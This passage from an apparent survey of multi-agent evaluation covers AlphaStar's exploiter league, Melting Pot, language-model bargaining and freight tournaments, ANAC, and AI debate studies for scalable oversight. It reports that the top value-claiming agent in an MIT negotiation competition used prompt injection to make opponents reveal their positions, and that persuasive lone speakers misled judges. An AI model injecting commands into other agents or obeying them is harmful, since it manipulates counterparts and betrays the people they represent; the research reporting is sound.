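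The result also depends on which agents are included in the group. In a small version of Colonel Blotto, self-play did worst of four training methods when the comparison used only its final agent. When Balduzzi and colleagues included every version saved during training, self-play moved slightly ahead of two of the other methods.

### AlphaStar's league of exploiters

DeepMind's AlphaStar used purpose-built opponents during training. Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues, in *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*, describe a league that ran for 44 days and accumulated almost 900 saved players. It trained three kinds of agent:

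- Three *main agents*, one for each of the game's playable races, trained against themselves and the rest of the league.
- Three *main exploiters* trained against the main agents to find their weaknesses.
- Six *league exploiters* trained against all past players to find strategies that nobody in the league could beat.

A copy of a main exploiter joined the league once the exploiter beat all three main agents in more than 70% of games or reached its time limit. The main agents could then practise against that copy, while the exploiter started again from a network that imitated human players.

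Main agents played difficult opponents more often than easy ones. In about half of their matches, the chance of drawing a past player was proportional to (1 − w)ᵖ, where w is the main agent's win rate against that player and p sets how strongly the draw favours hard opponents. With p = 1, a player that the main agent beats 30% of the time is drawn seven times as often as one it beats 90% of the time. Training for the average win rate instead could leave an agent vulnerable to a rare counter-strategy, because one bad matchup among hundreds barely changes the average.

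Vinyals and colleagues tested how much the exploiters contributed in a smaller experiment with one map and one race. The Elo column gives the main agents' rating against a fixed set of test opponents. The last column gives the whole league's relative population performance, where higher means harder to exploit.

| Agents in the league | Elo | Relative population performance |
|---|---|---|
| Main agents only | 1540 | 6% |
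| With main exploiters | 1693 | 35% |
| With league exploiters as well | 1824 | 62% |

Another comparison shows that Elo can miss a weakness. Agents trained by pure self-play had a rating of 1519, close to the 1540 of agents trained with a mixture of self-play and matches against past players. But the self-play agents' lowest win rate against their own earlier versions averaged 46%, compared with 71% for agents trained with the mixture.

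The exploiters also account for almost all the cycles in the league. Vinyals and colleagues counted only cycles in which every win rate was at least 70%, and found about 3 million that included an exploiter but only about 200 among main agents alone. A tournament limited to the main agents would therefore have made cycles seem unimportant in StarCraft.

AlphaStar's final rating on the game's public ladder was higher than that of 99.8% of ranked human players. It played under anonymous accounts, so opponents had little chance to study it and develop a counter-strategy. Vinyals and colleagues acknowledge that this test estimates strength but does not directly measure how exploitable AlphaStar would be in repeated play.

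### Opponents kept out of training

An agent may also do well in a test because it trained against the same opponents. In the rock-paper-scissors benchmark, a learning agent averaged about 220 points a match after training against all 43 programs. When Lanctot and colleagues trained it on 33 programs and tested it on the other ten, it averaged only 120 to 130.

*Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot* (Leibo, Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues, 2021) presents a DeepMind test suite with 21 game environments and about 85 test scenarios. Developers can train their agents in the environments as much as they like, but the agents meet their test opponents, called the *background population*, only in the test. The tested agents are the majority in some scenarios, while in others they are outnumbered by unfamiliar agents whose conventions they have to work out. The score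 is the tested agents' average reward.

Good training results did not always carry over to the test. In two coordination games, agents trained to maximise the group's total reward did about as well in training as agents trained to maximise their own, but in the test they scored closer to the level of random play. They had learned only to cooperate, so unfamiliar agents that did not cooperate could exploit them.

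A tournament with a fixed, familiar pool lacks this protection because developers can tune an agent to its opponents' habits. The entrant in the GLEE Competition did this by basing its demands on what the pool usually obtained.

### Purpose-built opponents for language models

An opponent can exploit a language model whose choices are predictable. *Do Language Models Mix?* (Foster, 2026) tested six models in a version of matching pennies, where one player wants their choices to match and the other wants them to differ. At equilibrium, the matching player picks each option half the time, even if one option offers them a larger prize. When the prize for matching on one option was eight times the base amount, the models picked that option in 95% to 99.7% of replies. An opponent that always chose the other option would earn 30% to 33% more than at equilibrium.

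When the prizes were balanced, the models almost always picked whichever option the prompt listed first. Gemma 4 did so in all 1,440 replies, and the three commercial models in 348 to 355 out of 360. Their choices averaged close to 50–50 only because Foster listed each option first equally often. An opponent that knew the order could have predicted nearly every choice, so a measure of exploitability has to specify what the opponent knows. With access to a random-number generator, the models followed prescribed probabilities much more closely, but most remained exploitable in the game.

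Conversations have too many possible moves for this kind of calculation, so researchers train an opponent instead. Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, used a bargaining game in which two players repeatedly divide goods they may value differently. They kept GPT-OSS-120B fixed, at its low reasoning setting, and trained the much smaller Qwen-2.5-7B against it by reinforcement learning. The small model learned to exploit the large one after about 50 training steps.

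Piche and colleagues also trained agents to cooperate but punish greed. A new opponent trained against a fixed copy of one of these agents learned to cooperate, and both sides benefited. Because the total payoff in this game isn't fixed, an opponent can gain without the agent losing. Counting only the opponent's gain could make successful cooperation look like a weakness, so tests should also report how the agent's own payoff changes.

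Prompting an opponent takes fewer resources than training one. *Instructing LLMs to Negotiate using Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) gave a simulated seller three hostile personas, including one that insults and threatens the buyer. GPT-5.4 earned almost nothing as a buyer in one of these settings, even with high reasoning effort, while a buyer trained to negotiate made a gain against all three personas. But three handwritten personas are a small sample of possible opponents, and the trained buyer may have weaknesses that none of them exposed. A reward near zero is also ambiguous, because a buyer earns nothing when it sensibly walks away from a bad offer.

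An opponent that beats one agent may be weak against others. *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information* (2026) warns that a negotiator trained against a single fixed opponent may learn strategies that work only on that opponent. This would be a flaw in a negotiator built as a product, but such a negotiator is still useful for testing, because a tester only needs to know whether the weakness it exploits exists.

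### Opponents that adapt between rounds

In CodeClash, opponents can adapt during a contest because the models can read logs of earlier rounds before revising their programs. Yang and colleagues ran 1,680 of these 15-round contests, ten for each pairing of the eight models in each of six games.

Normally the models can't see each other's programs, but in an additional experiment, three models received a copy of their opponent's code from the previous round. They played Core War, in which programs compete for control of a simulated computer's memory.

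| Model | Rounds in which it opened the opponent's code | Rounds won | Change from the usual setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 12.8% | 74.6% | +7.8 points |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 99.3% | 53.2% | −1.8 points |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 52.9% | 22.7% | −5.5 points |

The model that looked at its opponent's code the least had the largest gain. Some of these changes may be due to luck, since each pair played only ten contests, but there is no sign that reading the code helped a model target its opponent's weaknesses. A CodeClash rating from 2025 is therefore weak evidence of how a program would fare against an opponent that was good at finding its weaknesses.

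### Human-written programs as a reference

If all the models in a pool share a weakness, their matches against one another may never reveal it. Human entrants can reveal it. In the Colonel Blotto tournaments, people's entries exposed a weakness in the near-even splits that language models submitted. In CodeClash, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the highest overall rating but won no rounds against a program written by a human expert.

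Yang and colleagues also arranged human-written programs into two ladders, one with 58 programs for a robot-fighting game and one with 264 for Core War. To move up, a model had to beat the current program in most of seven rounds, including the last. No model completed either ladder. Most attempts ended because the model lost the last round, not because it lost most of the seven, so the last-round requirement explains part of the shortfall.

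*Can Vibe Coding Beat Graduate CS Students?* (Danassis, 2025) compared programs written by people and models on a larger scale. The programs ran delivery companies that bid for parcels and then planned routes for their vehicles. Four language models wrote 40 of the programs, students on a 2020 graduate course wrote 12, and members of a university laboratory wrote five as simple baselines. The programs played 38,304 matches across 12 round-robin tournaments, swapping companies so that neither side had an advantage.

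Students' programs took the top five places. The best won 96.6% of its matches, while the best model-written program won 85.2% and came sixth. Of the 40 model-written programs, 33 finished below a baseline that makes the same bid for every parcel. Danassis had the models fix the bugs in their programs before the tournament but left the students' programs as they were, so some of the students' programs lost matches because they crashed.

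However, the students were not a random sample. Eight had reached the top eight of their course tournament, and the other four had done well against the baselines. They also had two to three weeks to work on their programs. The results therefore compare selected human work with a broad set of programs written by models from 2025.

Programs from the same model varied widely. Using the same prompting method, GPT-5 produced one program that won 75% of its matches and another that won 22%. A single program is therefore a poor basis for rating a model in this kind of contest. About 70% of each program's opponents were also written by models, so the win rates mostly measure performance against other models' code.

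Danassis then gave GPT-5 Pro the winning student's program and asked for improvements. The revised version came tenth, winning an average of 89.7 matches per tournament instead of 108.2.

### How hard the testers searched

An agent can look safe because the search for its weaknesses was poor. Leibo and colleagues trained exploiters directly on individual Melting Pot scenarios for up to a billion steps, expecting them to reach roughly the best possible score. In two competitive games, agents that had never seen the scenarios sometimes scored higher. The test opponents were too strong for the exploiters to learn from, while the other agents had practised against opponents that improved along with them.

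Better methods of training opponents find more weaknesses. *A Robust and Opponent-Aware League Training Method for StarCraft II* reports that exploiters trained to pursue specific goals were much better at finding weaknesses than AlphaStar's original exploiters. In Go, researchers trained opponents that could beat professional-level programs, even though those programs had excellent results against ordinary players.

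A falling estimate of exploitability is hard to interpret for the same reason. *Beyond Reasoning* (2025) trained opponents against successive versions of Solly, an agent for the bluffing game Liar's Poker. The opponents won about 1 point a round against an early version but only about 0.25 against later ones. The later versions may have had fewer weaknesses, or weaknesses that were harder for the same learning method to find.

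Testers can tighten the lower bound by using several methods to search for strong opponents. *Mean-Field Diffuser* (2026) trains three opponents with different algorithms and uses the most successful one. *Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also has people try to beat the trained agents. To compare two agents fairly, testers need to search equally hard for opponents that beat each one, with the same access to prompts, code and past matches. Otherwise the agent they examined less closely will tend to look safer.

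Noise can make the estimate too high. A player that chooses at random has a true exploitability of zero, but in one of Lanctot and colleagues' smaller tests its measured value was 9.3 points a match. The measure uses the highest winnings among 43 opponents, a few of which will have been lucky. To avoid this, testers can choose the most successful opponent in one set of matches and measure its winnings in a new set.

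## Negotiation tournaments

Both sides in a negotiation can gain from a deal, and both can leave with nothing if the talks fail, whereas in chess one player's gain is the other's loss. The roles also differ, because buyers and sellers know different things and one of them usually has to name a price first. Each match therefore produces two profits instead of one winner, and organisers have to decide how to score them before they can fit ratings.

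### A tough bargainer that wins its matches but earns less

Suppose five agents bargain in pairs over a surplus of $100, the gap between the most the buyer would pay and the least the seller would accept. Four are moderate. When two moderate agents meet, they make a deal 95% of the time and split the surplus evenly. The fifth agent is tough. When it makes a deal with a moderate agent, it gets $70 and the moderate agent gets $30, but half of its negotiations end without a deal, and then both sides get nothing.

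| Score | Tough agent | Each moderate agent |
|---|---|---|
| Matches won, with ties as half a win | 75% | 44% |
| Share of the surplus in completed deals | 70% | 47% |
| Own profit per match | $35.00 | $39.38 |
| Joint gain per match | $50 | $84 |
| Deal rate | 50% | 84% |

The tough agent never earns less than its opponent in a match, yet it comes last on profit because its opponents earn $47.50 each per match when they trade with one another. If the pool had only two moderate agents, they would average $31.25 and the tough agent would come first on profit too.

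**Win or loss** scoring records each negotiation as a win, loss or draw, as in chess. An agent offered $40 of the $100 would score better by walking away with nothing, because that turns a loss into a draw.

**Own profit** is usually the measure closest to what a client wants. Expensive items can dominate the total, so some tournaments divide profit by the surplus available. Profit also depends on an agent's role, so a fair comparison is between agents in the same role, as in the GLEE Competition. An agent then gains nothing by hurting the other side unless doing so raises its own profit.

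**Joint gain** measures how good a deal is for two agents combined, which matters most when they negotiate several issues and can trade concessions. But both agents get the same score, so one that gives everything away can still score well.

**Deal rate** is easy to count but rewards bad deals. If the seller's minimum is above the buyer's maximum, any deal loses money for someone. The count can also be wrong. *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?* (Albayaydh and Zhao, 2026) compared two models in 30 free-form negotiations each. The software had missed some agreements, which made the gap between the models look much larger than it was. After correction, the success rates were about 97% and 93%, a difference of one negotiation.

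Tough bargaining doesn't always hurt an agent's results as much as it does in the example. *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (2026) compared 216 people, several language models and purpose-built statistical agents in trading games with more than two players. The statistical agents earned the most, although other players often rejected their aggressive proposals. A rejected proposal does little harm if the agent can make another one, whereas in the example a rejection ends the talks.

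### Five models as both buyer and seller

*Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information* includes a tournament in which five models from 2025 each played buyer and seller against every model, including itself. Each of the 25 pairings negotiated over the same 600 products, for 15,000 negotiations in total. The seller posted a price, and the two sides then negotiated for up to ten rounds. Agents made binding offers through a separate command, so a price mentioned in a message could not be mistaken for an offer.

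For 400 of the products, a deal could benefit both sides. On these, an agent's score is its average share of the surplus multiplied by its deal rate, which estimates its share per negotiation, counting failed talks as zero.

| Model | Buyer's share in deals | Buyer's score | Seller's share in deals | Seller's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 47.2% | 46.3% | 77.0% | 73.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 44.9% | 43.4% | 72.6% | 66.6% |
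| DeepSeek-V3 | 35.1% | 33.1% | 49.6% | 45.7% |
| GPT-4.1 | 34.1% | 32.1% | 57.7% | 54.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 24.3% | 21.0% | 57.6% | 54.7% |

In both roles, o3 had the largest share and the highest deal rate. As a seller, it opened at about three times its minimum price, while the others opened at about twice theirs. It then conceded faster than any other seller, so unlike the tough agent in the example, it became flexible after a tough start. Gemini 2.5 Flash conceded fastest as a buyer, and had the smallest share and the lowest deal rate, at 86.4%. Five models are too few to show that these habits caused the results, but they show that a large share and a high deal rate can go together.

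Gemini 2.5 Pro fits the expected trade-off better. Among sellers, it took the second-largest share but had the lowest deal rate, 91.7%.

DeepSeek-V3 was third as a buyer and last as a seller, so an average over both roles would hide its weakness as a seller. The seller's share of the surplus in self-play was 51.5% for DeepSeek-V3 and 67.7% for o3, so organisers can't correct for role by subtracting a fixed advantage for selling. The mix of products also matters, since DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4.1 swapped places when the items were expensive.

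The score excludes the 200 products for which the right result was no deal. As a buyer, o3 hardly ever accepted a loss on these products, but GPT-4.1, as the seller, went below its own minimum price in 11.5% of their negotiations. A score based on profit over all 600 products would reward o3 for these sales, which makes more sense for someone hiring a negotiator than for someone running a marketplace.

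### Separate ratings for asking and refusing

*Receiver Decides Agent-to-Agent Negotiations* (Sadab, Hasnain et al., 2026) studied a contest with no joint gain. A *requester* tries to raise money for a cause from a *holder*, which has $100 and instructions to keep as much as it can. The holder wins if it keeps more than half the money. Fifteen agents played both roles against one another in 1,049 games.

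The identity of the holder explained 47% of the variation in the amount of money transferred, and the identity of the requester explained 2%. Three holders that never lost and two models that Sadab and colleagues had trained to persuade accounted for much of this gap. Without them, the figures were 22% and 4%. The instruction to keep the money may also increase the holder's influence, but Sadab and colleagues did not test a neutral instruction.

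They gave each agent a separate Elo rating for each role. These are six of the fifteen:

| Agent | Requester rating | Holder rating | Games won as holder | Money given away as holder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 1433 | 1676 | 92.8% | 16.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 1381 | 1638 | 85.7% | 30.2% |
| Qwen3-8B, trained to persuade | 1379 | 1276 | 14.3% | 83.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 1372 | 1664 | 88.6% | 12.0% |
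| Grok 4.1 Fast | 1355 | 1707 | 100% | 0.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | 1328 | 1662 | 90.0% | 12.4% |

Win rates in the two roles were only weakly correlated (0.14). Systems with similar win rates could also have very different financial results. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 won almost equally often as holders, but Claude gave away two and a half times as much money.

Qwen3-8B has the lowest requester rating partly because of a technical fault. Its model calls failed on the first turn in 35 of its 70 games as requester, and the tournament scored these as wins for the holder. It won six of the other 35, or 17%, which matches the win rate of Claude Opus 4.6. Recording forfeits separately from defeats would have kept the failed calls from lowering its rating.

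The ratings predict the winner with 90.0% accuracy, but Sadab and colleagues calculated them from the same games, so each result had already moved the ratings towards predicting it. Even always predicting a win for the holder would be right in 83.2% of games. Fourteen of the fifteen holders have a higher rating than every requester, so the ratings predict a holder win in every game except those in which the persuasion-trained Qwen3-8B holds the money.

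Showing that the ratings can forecast results would require fitting them to some games and predicting others, ideally between agents that hadn't yet met. Sadab and colleagues call the ratings descriptive, but they did run this kind of test on a different measure. Holders that refused the opening request more often in half of their games tended to give away less in the other half (rank correlation −0.75).

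These holders can play perfectly by refusing everything, because they get nothing in return for their money. A seller who did the same would never make a sale, so a high rating as a holder is not evidence of skill at trade.

### The MIT competition between prompts

For *Advancing AI Negotiations*, Vaccaro, Caoson and colleagues (2025) ran a competition in which 253 people wrote prompts for negotiating agents. GPT-4o-mini powered every agent, so the agents differed only in their prompts. Entrants practised on the sale of a lamp and a lease, and the final round-robin used the sale of a chair, a lease and a job offer. The first version of the study covers about 120,000 negotiations. The version later published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* covers more than 180,000, according to MIT Sloan.

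Vaccaro and colleagues scored agents on the value they claimed, the total value they helped create, the impression they left on the other agent, and how few turns they needed. The agent that claimed the most value used *prompt injection*, putting commands in its messages that made its opponents reveal their bargaining positions. It ranked in the bottom 4% for the impression it left, which kept it from winning overall.

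The best agent overall planned each negotiation step by step and protected its private notes from its opponents. It made deals in 81% of its negotiations and ranked in the 93rd percentile for value claimed and the 99th for value created. Planning instructions may matter less for stronger models, since Zhu and colleagues found that their planning software helped weaker models a lot but frontier models only modestly. Prompt injection likewise works only while enough opponents in the pool obey the injected commands.

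The competition also produced evidence of the trade-off in the worked example. Vaccaro and colleagues had GPT-4.5 rate each prompt for warmth and dominance. Warmer agents made more deals and earned more overall in the lease and job negotiations, but they earned less in the deals they completed. More dominant agents earned more per deal but created less value for the pair. However, entrants wrote their own prompts, and those who asked for warmth may have differed in other ways, such as how carefully they prepared. *Personality engineering with AI agents* (2026) proposes a cleaner test in which researchers change an agent's warmth and dominance in small steps and hold everything else constant.

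Vaccaro and colleagues resampled results from a preliminary round to decide how many matches they needed. With 100 to 200 negotiations per agent, the same prompt usually won at least 95% of the simulated competitions. Luck was therefore unlikely to decide the winner, but the resampling kept the same opponents and scenario, so it can't show how the winner would do with different ones. A separate contest against people had reached 1,550 negotiations, fewer than ten per agent. Vaccaro and colleagues estimate that a reliable ranking would need at least 100 per agent.

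### Nine programs in a freight market

Real negotiators often compete with others on their own side of the market. A haulier can agree a price with a customer and still lose the job to a cheaper haulier. In *Before AI Agents Negotiate for Us*, de Avila-Armenta, Aquino-Ibarra and colleagues (2026) built a tournament around this problem in a simulated freight market. Shippers have goods to send, carriers transport them, and every shipper bargains with every carrier at the same time.

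When the talks end, a matching procedure pairs each shipper with at most one carrier. Shippers prefer the lowest price they agreed to, and carriers prefer the highest. After matching, no shipper and carrier would both prefer each other to the match they got. An agent without a match scores zero. A matched carrier earns the price minus a reference price for the route, so it can lose money. A matched shipper earns its sale price minus the costs of goods and transport.

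Nine programs played on both sides. Two followed fixed rules (R and RV), and one estimated the opponent's limit and tested several offers (IS). Two calculated the offer with the best expected result (OPT and OPT2), and two were trained to imitate OPT2 (ML and ML2). The last two used reinforcement learning. RL was trained against one opponent at a time, and RL2 with rivals competing for the same deal.

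In the balanced market, all nine programs played on each side in 400 negotiations. To create scarcity, the researchers removed two programs from one side. They ran 12 negotiations for each of the 36 possible pairs, so that each program was left out equally often. The table shows each carrier's match rate and average margin.

| Carrier | Balanced market | Carriers scarce | Shippers scarce |
|---|---|---|---|
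| ML2 | 79%, $99 | 84%, $112 | 62%, $65 |
| RL | 62%, $90 | 84%, $142 | 16%, $41 |
| OPT2 | 80%, $84 | 91%, $114 | 69%, $64 |
| OPT | 79%, $80 | 87%, $79 | 76%, $75 |
| IS | 69%, $71 | 82%, $115 | 23%, $31 |
| ML | 89%, $46 | 94%, $61 | 86%, $60 |
| RL2 | 92%, $29 | 93%, $36 | 92%, $36 |
| RV | 92%, −$22 | 93%, $0 | 89%, −$40 |
| R | 93%, −$46 | 93%, −$19 | 94%, −$62 |

A ranking by match rate would nearly reverse the ranking by profit. R found a match in 93% of the balanced negotiations because it accepted very low prices, and it lost money on average.

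RL did best when carriers were scarce, beating all eight rivals. When shippers were scarce, its match rate fell to 16%, from 62% in the balanced market. In training, it had never lost an agreed deal to a cheaper rival. Its profit fell proportionally less than its match rate, because it earned about $255 per match, up from about $146 in the balanced market. It still came fifth of nine, and earned more than three programs that found matches in about 90% of negotiations.

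RL2's match rate stayed above 91%, but de Avila-Armenta and colleagues point out that this doesn't prove its training helped, since the untrained R was just as steady. RL2 also earned little. One of its inputs describes how its other negotiations are going, but this input never changed during training, so RL2 could not learn to use it. As a shipper, it opened with offers close to the most it could pay, and carriers accepted at once.

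The tournament separated carriers much better than shippers. After correcting for the number of comparisons, 27 to 30 of the 36 differences between carriers were statistically significant in each condition. Among shippers, eight were significant in the balanced market, eight when shippers were scarce and none when carriers were scarce. All of these were RL2's losses to the other eight programs. ML2, the top carrier in the balanced market, came eighth as a shipper, but the tournament gives no basis for ranking the programs other than RL2 in that role. The ratings in Game Arena's Bargaining game were also close together.

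**Language models.** The researchers then tested nine open-weight models with 1 to 72 billion parameters. Each model joined R, OPT2 and ML2 on one side of a small market for 40 negotiations per role, and the researchers compared profits within that side. Against OPT2 and ML2, the models lost 32 of 36 comparisons and won none. The other four were inconclusive.

The models won four comparisons with R, all as carriers. Two of those wins went to models that often failed to get a match, because scoring zero beat R's average loss of $61. One of them, the 70-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1, made a match in only 2.5% of negotiations. Its replies took about 92 seconds on the researchers' single graphics card, over the 90-second limit, so its result reflects the hardware and the time limit rather than bargaining skill. Llama 3.3 had the highest average profit of any shipper, $1,264 compared with R's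 $1,163, but the difference was not significant.

These were small or older models, each tested with a single prompt, so the losses are weak evidence about the frontier models of late 2026. The researchers all work for Freight Technologies, which develops automated freight negotiation, and they disclose this as a possible competing interest. The prices are synthetic, and each program ran with one configuration that was not tuned for these markets.

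### ANAC and the success of a simple strategy

The Automated Negotiating Agents Competition (ANAC) has run every year since 2010. In its classic format, two programs negotiate over several issues, and each scores a deal by adding up the points its private table gives for each issue. Many entrants put effort into *opponent modelling*, inferring the other side's preferences from its offers.

In 2022, Dave de Jonge introduced a much simpler strategy called MiCRO, short for "Minimal Concession in Reply to new Offers". MiCRO ranks every possible deal by preference and proposes the best one first. It moves one step down the list only when the opponent makes a new offer. If the opponent repeats an earlier offer, MiCRO repeats one of its own. It has no model of the opponent, no machine learning and no settings to tune.

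MiCRO outperformed the strongest entrants from four editions of ANAC. It also entered the 2022 competition, and *MiCRO for Multilateral Negotiations* (2025) reports that it formed the best equilibrium among the submitted agents, meaning that neither side could gain by switching away from it. De Jonge concluded that ANAC's scenarios might be too simple to reward more sophisticated methods, and offered MiCRO as a way to test scenarios and strategies, not as a practical negotiator.

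The earlier winners had beaten their rivals, but this wasn't evidence that opponent modelling made them strong. Every entrant that used it took on the same added complexity, and nobody had entered a simple strategy good enough to show that the extra work was unnecessary. A fixed group of scenarios adds to the problem, because entrants can succeed by exploiting regularities that other negotiations lack. Entering a simple reference strategy takes little effort and provides a check on both problems.

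In the freight market, by contrast, the simplest programs came last among carriers. This is compatible with the ANAC result, because R follows a different rule from MiCRO and the freight market adds competition from rivals. It suggests that how much sophistication helps depends on what makes a scenario difficult.

ANAC has since changed its scoring, and its *Automated Negotiation League* for 2027 will score agents on both the deals they make and how well they mislead opponents about their preferences. An agent could therefore win the league even if a more honest rival made more profitable deals.

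### A benchmark whose ranking changes with the game

A widely used test by Abdelnabi and colleagues has six parties negotiate over five issues, such as the height of a new tower. One model plays all six, so the test measures self-play. The main score is the percentage of games ending in a deal acceptable to at least five parties, including the two with a veto. Carrasco Pollo, Kapetangeorgis and colleagues (2026), in *[Re] Benchmarking LLM Capabilities in Negotiation through Scoreable Games*, ran the test on more models. They also wrote a simple program in which each party adjusts an earlier proposal, one issue at a time in random order, until the deal meets that party's minimum.

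| Game | GPT-4 (original study) | Qwen2.5-72B | GPT-4o mini | Mistral Small | Simple program |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base game | 81% | 85% | 55% | 80% | 63% |
| Game 1 | 65% | 80% | 35% | 25% | 79% |
| Game 2 | 70% | 30% | 15% | 40% | 68% |
| Game 3 | 86% | 80% | 55% | 0% | 83% |

The new model results come from 20 runs per game, so a gap of 10 percentage points is a difference of only two runs and could easily be luck. Mistral Small's fall from 80% to 0% is far too large to be explained that way. The model did better than GPT-4o mini in the base game and much worse in Game 3. Carrasco Pollo and colleagues conclude that the benchmark doesn't support an objective comparison between models.

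GPT-4o mini and Qwen2.5-72B were also tested with 16 versions of the prompt. GPT-4o mini's success rate ranged from 5% to 65% and Qwen's from 80% to 95%, so Qwen led with every version. The order reversed when success was defined as a deal acceptable to all six parties. Over all 16 versions, GPT-4o mini reached such a deal in 8% of runs, compared with 2% for Qwen.

On that stricter measure, the simple program beat GPT-4 in all four games, though only by 82% to 81% in Game 3. In Game 1, it satisfied all six parties 70% of the time, compared with 10% for GPT-4.

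## Debate and persuasion tournaments

The final price in a negotiation shows how much each side gained. Debates and persuasion attempts have no price, so the result depends on an audience, which is either the judge of a debate or a listener who may change its answer, agree to a request or hand over money. A debate or persuasion rating describes how a speaker does with that audience, and another audience might rank the speakers differently.

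### Speakers, listeners and topics

The simplest model of persuasion gives each speaker a strength, each listener a resistance and each topic an effect:

log-odds of success = speaker's strength − listener's resistance + topic effect

It has the same form as Bradley-Terry, with the listener in the opponent's place, and the same software can fit it.

Suppose two speakers, P and Q, each try to persuade a trusting listener and a sceptical one. On an ordinary topic, P's odds of persuading the trusting listener are 4 to 1 and Q's are 2 to 1. A speaker's odds are divided by 8 if the listener is the sceptic and doubled if the topic is easy. In log-odds, P's strength is 1.39, Q's is 0.69, the sceptic's resistance is 2.08 and the easy topic adds 0.69.

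| Speaker | Trusting, ordinary topic | Sceptical, ordinary topic | Trusting, easy topic | Sceptical, easy topic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 80% | 33% | 89% | 50% |
| Q | 67% | 20% | 80% | 33% |

P's odds are twice Q's in every column, although the gap in percentage points ranges from 9 to 17.

As with Bradley-Terry ratings, the fit corrects for an uneven schedule, provided that shared listeners connect the speakers.

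The model fails when the better speaker depends on who is listening, which statisticians call an *interaction*. Suppose P's confident style works on a trusting listener but puts off a sceptic, so P persuades the first 80% of the time and the second 20%, while Q persuades them 67% and 33% of the time. Both speakers succeed half the time overall, so the fitted model rates them as equals and predicts that each will persuade the trusting listener 73% of the time and the sceptic 27%. All four predictions are wrong, and more matches wouldn't improve them. The ranking also depends on the mix of listeners, since P would lead by 60% to 56% with a second trusting listener but trail by 40% to 44% with a second sceptic instead.

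Organisers can check for interactions by comparing two speakers' log-odds with each listener. Under the model, the gap must be the same for every listener, but in this example P leads by 0.69 with the trusting listener and trails by 0.69 with the sceptic.

In a debate, both speakers face the same judge, who has to choose one of them, so the judge's general resistance cancels out:

log-odds of i beating j = i's strength − j's strength + advantage of i's side

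The last term allows for one side of a question being easier to defend. If each pair debates the question twice and swaps sides, that advantage cancels on average. Swapping doesn't remove a judge's preference for one speaker's style, which can even produce the cyclic preferences described earlier. A careless judge makes the speakers look closer in skill. If a judge picks the winner at random in half of all debates, a true gap of 200 Elo points will appear to be about 90.

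### The debate tournaments of 2024

The early tournaments came from AI safety research. Researchers hoped that a judge who knows less than the debaters could still find the truth by hearing them argue. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes et al., 2024) tested this with questions about science-fiction stories. Two debaters read the story and argued for different answers. The judge saw only their arguments, and software marked the quotations that really came from the story.

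Khan and colleagues entered 20 debaters built from four models, the strongest being GPT-4-Turbo. Some debaters wrote up to 32 drafts of each argument and used the one that another model rated most persuasive. The debaters competed in a four-round Swiss tournament, in which each pair argued both sides of 291 questions and GPT-4-Turbo judged.

Each debater received an overall rating and was also rated as if it were two players, one arguing for the correct answer and the other for the incorrect one. Debaters were more persuasive when arguing for the correct answer, and this advantage grew with their overall rating.

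The advantage matters because it predicts how often the judge will be right. When two copies of the same debater meet, their skill is equal, so the judge's accuracy depends only on the gap between that debater's two ratings. A gap of 200 points implies 76% accuracy. Khan and colleagues ran debates between copies on 400 new questions and found that judge accuracy rose with the debaters' overall rating. When the debaters were copies of GPT-4-Turbo using the best of 16 drafts, the model judge was right 76% of the time, compared with 48% without a debate. Human judges improved from 60% to 88%.

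When one speaker argued for a single answer and the judge could only ask questions, the relationship reversed, and more persuasive speakers made the judge less accurate. Persuasive skill can therefore help or mislead an audience, depending on whether an opponent can reply.

The ratings also depended on the judge. When Khan and colleagues had Claude 2.1 and GPT-3.5-Turbo judge the same matches, some debaters changed rank. The ratings were most spread out with GPT-4-Turbo, the best of the three judges, as one would expect if weaker judges guess more often.

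Some evidence suggests that human judges would have ranked the debaters differently again. The model judges gave one GPT-4-Turbo debater 141 points, a Claude 2.1 debater 79 and a GPT-3.5-Turbo debater −60. With human judges, the Claude and GPT-3.5 debaters had nearly the same results, despite the 139-point gap under model judges, and both did clearly worse than GPT-4-Turbo. Khan and colleagues concluded that people and models differ in what persuades them. The evidence is indirect because the human judges saw each debater argue only alone or against a copy of itself, never against the other two.

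*On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) extended the idea to nine tasks, including mathematics, logic and questions about images. The researchers rated five debaters from 512 pairings, with Gemini 1.5 Pro as the judge. All five again did better on the correct side, but this advantage did not clearly grow with overall rating. The judge was more accurate with higher-rated debaters when it had to rely on them for information from a text it couldn't see. When the judge had the same information as the debaters, the ratings were closer together and had little connection with its accuracy.

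The two tournaments differed in more than their tasks. Kenton and colleagues had their debaters give only opening statements for this test, so nobody could rebut a false claim. They also suspected that Gemini judges favoured their own model family, because GPT-3.5 was rated lower than its general ability suggested. With five debaters, one bias like this can noticeably change the relationship between rating and accuracy.

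These results are mainly of historical interest, because the models date from 2023 and early 2024. Later in 2024, Arnesen, Rein and Michael reported that training models to win debates against themselves also improved judge accuracy. In October 2025, two research groups studied what happens when there is no correct answer and whether rewarding truth directly works better than rewarding persuasion. The early tournaments had left both questions open.

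### Arguing for or against a model's usual answer

In *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025) used moral dilemmas and other questions of opinion. They first asked four models each question five times, then reworded the question and asked again. They kept the 145 questions on which all four models gave stable answers and treated those answers as the models' prior views.

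The models then debated in a round-robin judged by Claude 3.5 Haiku. OpenAI's o3 came first with 111 points, followed by Claude Sonnet 4 with 13, while GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash scored below zero. All four had higher ratings when they defended their prior view than when they argued against it. Yet when GPT-5 compared individual arguments without being told which ones matched a model's prior view, it rated those against that view as clearer and more relevant.

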